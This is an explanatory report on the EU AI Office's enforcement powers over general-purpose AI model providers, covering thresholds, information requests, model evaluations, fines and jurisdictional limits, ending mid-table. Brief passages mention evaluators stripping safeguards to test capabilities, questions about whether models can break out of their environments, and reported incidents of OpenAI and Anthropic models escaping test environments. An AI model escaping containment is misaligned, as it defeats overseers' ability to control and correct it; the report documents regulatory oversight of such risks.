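# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI and the absence of a global equivalent

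## General-purpose AI models, the EU AI Office and the limits of jurisdiction

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through this office, to demand documents from those developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. These powers come from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, and apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. No global body has any of these powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. Smuha notes in the *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that when the EU chose binding rules, regulators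 elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

However, most of the companies with the most capable models are American, and the EU has authority over them only to the extent that they do business in Europe. What counts as doing business there depends on some definitions.

### Models, systems and providers

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. An AI system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained network underneath, which one company may build and many others may put into their own products. Recital 97 gives legal certainty as the reason for distinguishing the two.

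Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other products. Because this definition is imprecise, the Commission has added a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on a large body of data takes about that many operations. The threshold is only a guide, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European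 Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation in the meantime.

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The European Commission holds that the existing definitions cover them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has the kind of interface that makes it an AI system.

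The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which excludes most of them. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, though the Act relaxes this for some models under free and open-source licences.

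"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, and doing so brings the provider under the Act. The Commission reads the term broadly, to include offering a model for download, through a cloud service, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or inside an app. A company's use of a model in its internal processes can count too, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

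### Models with systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, loss of human control over an AI, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

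A general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the indicative figure for counting as a general-purpose model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach it.

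The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 52*. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end only if the Commission accepts it and notifies the provider. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

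The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. This power covers models that fall below the threshold but are just as capable or influential, and models that a provider failed to report. Six months after such a designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The 10^25 threshold is a crude proxy for which models are "the most advanced", and it becomes outdated as models improve. The Act obliges the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Until the Commission does so, the threshold can misclassify models in two ways. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. Larger training budgets also put models above it that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission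 can correct the first error by designating a model, and providers can address the second by contesting the presumption. Both remedies depend on the Commission having people who can judge what a model is capable of.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the AI Office before the AI Act, which the office enforces, became law. The office is not an independent agency but part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The Act specifies that its references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so the Commission holds the legal powers and the office carries out the work.

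The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists an "AI Safety" unit and a "Regulation and Compliance" unit, but also units for robotics, innovation policy and AI in health. The office therefore supervises AI developers while promoting the use of AI in Europe, and it answers to a body that also has to consider trade relations and industrial policy. This raises a reasonable concern about its independence. However, Christoph points out that a single central enforcer avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, where 27 national authorities differ in resources and consistency.

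The Act relies on national authorities to supervise most AI systems. Each member state designates a market surveillance authority, which can request documents, evaluate systems already on sale and impose fines. It also designates a notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. If a German company builds a recruitment tool on an American model, the German authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The national authority has no powers over the model, but it may ask the Commission to use its powers.

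In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI shifted some power from national authorities to the AI Office. This package of amendments, enacted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), gave the Office exclusive competence over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Member states had been slow to set up enforcement. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026).

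The timetable for general-purpose models has four dates:

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers begin, without powers for the Commission to enforce them.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers begin.
- 2 August 2027: deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the start date for enforcement against model providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even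 recall AI models".

### Making rules and enforcing them

States often make rules about conduct abroad. A country may tax its citizens' foreign income, or forbid foreign companies to fix the prices its consumers pay. Lawyers call this power prescriptive jurisdiction. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to make someone comply, for instance by searching an office or seizing money, and it is much narrower. A state may not use this power on another state's territory without that state's permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

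The Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Google is based in California, where the Commission cannot collect the fine itself, but the authorities of the member states can collect it in Europe because Google has offices, customers and income there. If Google had no property in Europe, the Commission would have to rely on an American court or on Google's wish to keep trading in Europe. The fine also drew in the United States, whose government can act on Google directly. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price.

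The EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out much that might affect Europe. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers model providers in any country, but only if they place a model on the EU market. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that is used in the EU, but it has no matching clause for models. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a developer that sells its model only outside Europe when another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, thinks the developer could well be covered, but adds that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

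The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify, which may arise while a model is still in training. The Commission's FAQ refers to notifying models that are "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a developer with no plans to release a model in Europe does not have to report it, however powerful it is. The Act also leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

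The Act is also harder to enforce against providers of general-purpose models outside the EU than against providers of other imported AI systems. For imported systems, the authorities can usually hold somebody inside the EU responsible, because the Act gives duties to importers and distributors. The law firm Freshfields notes that those roles do not exist for general-purpose models. Instead, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to deal with the provider's obligations, before it places a model on the market. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU but does not put the provider's servers, staff or bank accounts within its reach.

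The Commission's main means of enforcement is therefore its control over access to the EU market. It can base a fine on a company's worldwide turnover and order a model off the EU market, but a company with few assets in Europe can weigh both threats against the value of its European business.

### Five things a supervisor may be able to do

AI supervisors differ so much in name and legal form that it is more useful to compare their powers. A supervisor may have a right to be told that a model exists or that something has gone wrong. It may be able to see the developer's documents, and to test the model instead of relying on the developer's account of it. It may be able to order changes, up to removing the model from use. It may also be able to punish a developer that refuses, and without this power the other four depend on the developer's goodwill.

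Each of the supervisor's abilities also raises the questions of whom it covers and where it applies. For the EU, the answers follow from Articles 2 and 52 and from the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Commission's powers.

| Ability | Form in the EU | Over whom | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be told | Notice of a model within two weeks; reports of serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Models on the EU market or on their way to it |
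| See documents | Formal request for information | All providers under the Act | Files may be anywhere, but the provider has to hand them over |
| Test the model | Evaluation by the Commission or its experts | All providers under the Act, on certain conditions | Access depends on the provider, backed by fines |
| Order a change | Compliance or risk-reduction measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall | All providers under the Act, on certain conditions | Removal covers the EU market only |
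| Punish refusal | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | All providers under the Act | Forced collection only from assets in the EU, unless another state helps |

The "over whom" column matters as much as the list of abilities, because a government may have all five over developers in its own territory but none over a foreign developer whose model its citizens use every day. It also matters whether the supervisor has an ability by right. A testing institute that examines models at the developers' invitation may learn as much as the AI Office does, but any developer can end that access to its models by withdrawing the invitation.

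## What the AI Office can demand, test, order and fine

The Commission uses its powers over model providers to enforce three articles of the AI Act. Article 53 sets duties for all providers, including a general duty to cooperate with the authorities. Article 54 covers authorised representatives, and Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these articles.

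The European Commission prefers to settle problems without opening a case. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when talks are not enough. The AI Office has held such talks since August 2025, a year before it could compel anyone to take part.

### How a case starts

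The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative after monitoring providers, or at a national authority's request, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 162*. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model it is built on, the AI Office must provide that information.

These rules give members of the public no way to complain directly to the Commission, but anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute thinks such complaints might also cover general-purpose models, in which case the authority could pass them to the Commission. This reading has yet to be tested.

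Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, can complain directly. They are likely to notice a breach because they work with the model every day and its provider must give them technical documentation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has a complaint form. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give reasons for its suspicion. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may still hesitate to report a supplier its whole product depends on. Employees and others who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool anonymously. They may be the only people who know that a company has left an incident unreported.

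The panel of independent scientists, formally the Scientific Panel, can propose models for designation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

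These outside routes could be important. The Commission has said that its oversight of companies that follow the Code of Practice, its voluntary rulebook for model providers, will focus on whether they keep to the code. The Future of Life Institute argues that reports from outsiders become more important if the Commission monitors less broadly.

### Requests for information

A formal case will usually begin with a request for documents. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to demand the documentation that a provider must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to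 send a request on its behalf. A provider may answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible for what they supply.

The Commission can request information only from the provider, not from the cloud company that hosts the model or a contractor that tested it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it can question such third parties. A request also yields only what the company knows, so a provider that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen has no results to hand over.

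### Testing the model

The AI Office can test models itself after consulting the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* permits the Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it requested were insufficient, or to investigate EU-level systemic risks. The second ground applies only to models already classed as posing systemic risk. For any other model, the Office must first request documents and find them insufficient.

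Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface through which other software can call a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) records. The Commission may demand:

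- access to the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour
- access to its source code and to the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

An evaluator with the model's weights can learn much more than an ordinary customer can. A customer who asks a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon usually gets a refusal, which may come from the model or from a filter around it. The evaluator can remove the filter, retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, and find out what it can do. That matters if someone might later steal the weights or get around the safeguards.

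The provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and prepare the model for them.

The Commission sets the terms of access in each decision. It can specify tools, deadlines and minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot formally comply while offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. The regulation does not specify whether access to weights means a copy on the Commission's machines or supervised work on the provider's, a large difference for a company worried about theft.

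Outside experts may do the testing. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. It has to look at their ownership, staff and information security, and at any contracts they have had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object to an expert, and the Commission may end an appointment if the expert is not independent or cannot keep secrets. The rule on contracts could be awkward, because many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned by working for the companies that make them.

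All this access still depends on the provider, since the Commission cannot send anyone to San Francisco to run the test.

### Orders, commitments and emergency measures

If documents or tests reveal a problem, *Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" three kinds of measures from the provider. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine, so in practice the request works as an order.

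| Measure | Condition in Article 93 |
|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Necessary and appropriate |
| Reduce a systemic risk | Necessary and appropriate, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate |

The conditions for using these powers are oddly uneven. The provision on ordering compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties for the most dangerous models. If a provider protects its model weights badly, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55, but it seems to need an evaluation before it can order specific risk reductions. Withdrawal is the most drastic measure, yet Article 93 does not require an evaluation for it. The general EU principle of proportionality still applies, and a court would probably expect strong evidence before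 accepting that a milder measure was not enough.

Providers also have procedural rights. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to the safeguards in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. These require an authority to state its reasons and normally to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is urgent, the authority may act before hearing from the company.

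If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers a commitment to reduce a risk, the Commission can instead make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where investigations often end with a company promising to change its behaviour and no finding that it broke the law. This is quicker than litigation, and its value depends on how precise the commitment is. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitment, if the information behind the decision was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

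Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may take interim measures in an emergency before it opens proceedings. It may, for instance, keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

The power to impose interim measures may be vulnerable in court. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such measures, and the Act lets the Commission adopt implementing rules only on how it conducts evaluations and fining proceedings. A provider could argue that banning a model, even for a few weeks, is more than a matter of procedure. The Digital Services Act, by comparison, includes interim measures in the law itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the implementing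 regulation only describes how it will do so when time is short. That argument seems fair, but only the Court of Justice can settle it.

### Fines

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

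- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- it failed to answer a request for information, or answered incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- it failed to carry out a measure under Article 93
- it failed to give access for an evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute thinks "relevant provisions" probably include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a powerful model or appointing a representative. If so, a company could face a fine for failing to report a powerful model, even if the model is harmless.

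Article 101 caps a model provider's fine at 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, because 3% would be only €3 million. The fixed amount is the ceiling for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. Small and mid-sized companies that break the Act's rules for AI systems face the lower of two such figures, but Article 101 contains no similar relief for model providers.

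These are maximums. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for all four grounds for a fine, and the Future of Life Institute reads it that way too. Christoph's article gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but those figures match Article 99(5), which punishes false information given to authorities about AI systems. If Firm A refused to hand over documents, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million, compared with €200 million under the lower ceiling.

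Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full versions under confidentiality terms.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. If a provider hid an incident until September 2026 and the Commission asked about it in September 2030, the Commission could impose a fine until September 2035. Later steps could extend this to September 2036 at most, not counting time in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years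 to enforce it, and steps to collect the money restart that period too.

The Commission often uses periodic penalty payments, which grow every day until a company complies, to make companies stop doing something, but it cannot impose them on model providers. Article 101 mentions such payments when it describes how to set the amount of a penalty, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its time limits. Neither text gives the Commission the power to impose them on model providers, and the Commission cannot create a new penalty through an implementing regulation. The references appear to be left over from another law or an earlier draft. A provider that prefers a fine to opening its servers can therefore pay once and wait. The Commission could try to fine it again for continuing to refuse, but would have to repeat the procedure.

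### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office a wider remit and stronger tools, but only for supervising AI systems. It did not change Articles 88 to 94 or 101. The Office is solely responsible for systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, so moving a chatbot business into a separate subsidiary does not remove it from the Office's supervision. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including products under EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border agencies and banks.

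For the systems it supervises, the Office gained powers that it lacks over models, as the European Union's amending regulation sets out:

| Power | Over AI systems in its remit | Over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | Yes, in the EU | No |
| Question staff on the spot | Yes, during an inspection | No |
| Order a company to preserve data | Yes | No express power |
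| Impose daily penalties | Yes | No |
| Ceiling for false information | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million |

Inspectors can copy records and seal offices, and national police can help them if a company resists. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For Firm A, whose turnover averages about €55 million a day, that is roughly €2.7 million a day. At that rate, it would have paid €600 million after 219 days, the same as the maximum single fine for a model provider.

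The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table, because the largest model providers also sell their own chatbots. Inspectors examining the chatbot business might find documents about the underlying model. The Omnibus limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules for models. The Office would still need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, and a provider would surely object if the inspection looked like a pretext. Even then, inspectors could enter only premises in the EU, and an American developer may keep few technical records there.

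### Why the powers end at the EU market

This limit comes mainly from the Act's legal basis. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to make AI safe. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data. Most of the Act depends on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that its internal market works properly. The Court of Justice enforced that condition in 2000, when it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because the EU had used its market powers for rules that did too little to improve the market.

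This is why the Act treats an AI model as a product and ties the provider's duties to placing it on the EU market. It is debatable how far that condition covers models used only inside a company.

The Commission can order risk reductions only for a systemic risk "at Union level". This limit hardly matters for the gravest dangers, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic threatens Europe along with everywhere else. It matters more for harm confined to a region outside Europe. If a model proved especially good at spreading ethnic hatred in the languages of one African country, the Commission would struggle to justify such an order, even if a company also offered the model in Europe.

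The Act excludes national security, so the AI Office has no power over how an army uses a system made only for military purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry must still meet the usual obligations for the public version. But some of the most dangerous uses of AI are in intelligence and warfare, where EU governments have kept control.

Withdrawal orders have the same limit. Springlex's annotated copy of the provision, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes the Act's definition of making a model available as supplying it "on the Union market". An order to restrict or withdraw a model therefore stops its supply in the EU but not elsewhere. This may not protect Europeans, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

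In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a question similar to whether the Commission could order changes that apply worldwide. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had ordered Google to remove certain links about individuals from its search results worldwide, and fined it €100,000 when it removed them only from its European sites. The Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all member states and, where necessary, take steps to discourage users in the EU from finding them through other versions.

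The Court nevertheless accepted that the EU could pass a law requiring worldwide removal, since a link seen abroad can still harm someone in Europe, but found that the legislators had not done so. It added that EU law did not prohibit a national authority from ordering it after weighing the rights at stake. Nine days after that judgment, in a case about insults on Facebook, the Court held that another EU law did not prevent national courts from ordering worldwide removal, within the limits of international law.

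Applied to AI, this reasoning makes an order for worldwide withdrawal look very unlikely, because the Act expressly ties withdrawal to the EU market. The reach of an order to reduce a risk is less clear, because Article 93 does not specify where the reduction must take effect. The Commission could argue that Europe is safe only if the provider fixes the model everywhere. The provider could answer, citing *Google v CNIL*, that EU legislators must say so clearly if they want worldwide effects. In practice the dispute may not arise, since a company that retrains a model for Europe may find it cheaper to offer the same version to everyone, though it would be free to keep the old one for customers elsewhere.

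The Commission's findings about a model are less confined to Europe than its orders. The weights it tests may be the same ones that run in Texas or Tokyo, in which case any dangerous ability it discovers is present there too. The Act's confidentiality rules limit how far the Commission can pass on such findings. It may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have agreed to protect it.

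### Does worldwide turnover give the EU leverage abroad?

Although the AI Office's powers cover only the EU market, the ceiling on its fines depends on worldwide turnover, so a company cannot lower it by booking sales in California or Singapore. A fine of up to €600 million should get the attention of Firm A's directors wherever they are based.

The reply is right about the size of the threat, but worldwide turnover only affects how large a fine can be, not what conduct the Commission can punish. If Firm A keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe and the Act does not apply to that model, the Commission cannot fine the firm over it, however much the firm earns.

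Collecting a fine is a separate problem. Under Article 299 of the same treaty, a Commission decision that fines a company is enforceable in every member state. A national authority checks only that the decision is authentic. The Commission can then use that country's ordinary procedures, supervised by its courts, to seize money or property. No such rule binds courts outside the EU. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, and California's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines.

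The Commission's remaining leverage depends on how much the company has to lose in Europe. Suppose that Firm A earns a quarter of its turnover there, €5 billion, and keeps a fifth of that as profit. The maximum fine would take about seven months of its European profits. The firm would go to court and probably stay. If it instead earned only 2% of its turnover in Europe, or €400 million, with a profit of €80 million, the same fine would take seven and a half years of European profits, and leaving might be cheaper. Leaving would not cancel a fine for past conduct, but the Commission could collect it only from assets the firm still had in the EU. A heavier fine can therefore make a company with a small European business more likely to leave, after which the Commission can no longer see its documents or test its new models.

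Turnover is also a poor measure of danger. A young company may use investors' money to train one of the world's most capable models before it has much revenue. Its maximum fine would then be €15 million, possibly less than it spent on computing power to train the model.

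## The first information requests and the staff behind them

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office. Press reports give later dates because the news came out over the following week. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the information requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the Commission's public confirmation to 1 September.

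### Safety questions and copyright questions

The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, and a larger group of more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their sites. The Office also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

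*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes two October speeches in which Virkkunen described the requests again. In Dublin on 14 October, the commissioner listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Under security, that speech included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, a point missing from Euractiv's August account.

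Only some developers of advanced models received the safety questions, and the Commission did not say which. Virkkunen told Euractiv that this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers for months. A request is therefore not a sign of suspicion, and a company that did not receive one may have answered earlier.

The Commission contacted the larger group about copyright policies and summaries of training data. These developers had not published the required form or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. According to Euractiv, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none at all.

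Other reports describe a wider questionnaire for the larger group. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training. Mätzler's account may explain the difference, because it mentions additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Reporters could easily have merged the two sets of questions. Virkkunen's version is the most specific, so the figure of 30 probably counts the companies asked about copyright and training data. None of these reports gives the number of companies that received the safety questions.

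### Simple requests and binding decisions

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law that the Digital Services Act also uses. Under those laws, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, but it can be fined for giving false or misleading information in reply. The Commission can also demand the information by a formal decision. The company must then reply or risk a fine, though it can challenge the decision in court. The Commission often starts with a simple request because it is quicker to issue and gives the company less to contest.

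On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent Microsoft a request for information about risks from the AI features of its search engine, Bing. On 17 May it followed up with a binding request for internal documents and data (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Microsoft had ten days to comply.

The AI Act is less clear on this point. Article 91 mentions only "requests", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. Read literally, these articles would let the Commission fine a company for ignoring even a simple request. Euractiv, however, describes a two-step process in which the Commission must send a new request to a company that doesn't reply before it can impose a fine. The wording of Article 91 partly supports that reading, since a request has to warn only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading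 answers. A company that didn't reply could argue that nobody had warned it of a fine for silence. The Commission can avoid this argument by sending a second, explicit demand, but that adds several weeks.

### What had followed by December

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under the rules for general-purpose models. AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In the autumn the Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. Some reports called this an investigation, but the known steps were again requests for information.

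In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for instance on computing power and test results.

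Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had already told journalists on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced". That is accurate if it means that the powers were in force, but the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them. The public record may understate its work, because the Commission had said before August that it would continue its technical talks with providers and, if anything, intensify them, but outsiders cannot judge what those talks achieved.

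### How many people supervise the models

Figures for the AI Office's capacity range from 36 people to 160, mostly because they count different things. The lowest, 36, is for the evaluation unit and comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports two figures from Virkkunen's written answer to a member of the European Parliament in June 2026. The highest, 160, is a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, and is cited by Christoph.

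| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 140 | Everyone employed by the AI Office, June 2026 |
| More than 40 | Staff of its AI safety unit, June 2026 |
| 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates models, late July 2026 |
| 60 | Members of the Scientific Panel, who are outside advisers |
| At least 160 | Staff that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 |

The total of 140 includes units that do not supervise models. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures of 36 and 40 probably count the same unit on different dates or in different ways. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September, so it had not grown noticeably since June.

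The think tank Pour Demain's figure of 160 counts only supervisors of general-purpose models, while the 140 people the Office already has include staff who do other work. If the safety unit now does most of the supervision, it would have to become about four times as large to reach 160. Pour Demain also judged the Office's projected budget inadequate.

The safety unit's 40 people are not many for this job. The Office contacted more than 30 companies in August, so the unit has little more than one person per company, although other units can handle copyright. The safety unit also has to prepare evaluations, read incident reports and continue the technical talks. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office as a whole a large new group of AI systems to supervise. The Office gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and from a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in the same Commission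 department.

The two sets of questions from August also need different kinds of staff. Anyone with a web browser can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but judging an answer about the theft of model weights is much harder. A developer might write that only a few employees can copy the weights and that software blocks large transfers out of its data centre. Someone at the Office then has to know whether those measures would stop a criminal gang, or a foreign intelligence service with an accomplice inside the company, and what to ask if the answer is vague.

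### The pace of the Digital Services Act

Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, whose duties began in late August 2023. Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reports a large round of requests the following January. Its first steps compare with those of the AI Office as follows:

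| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
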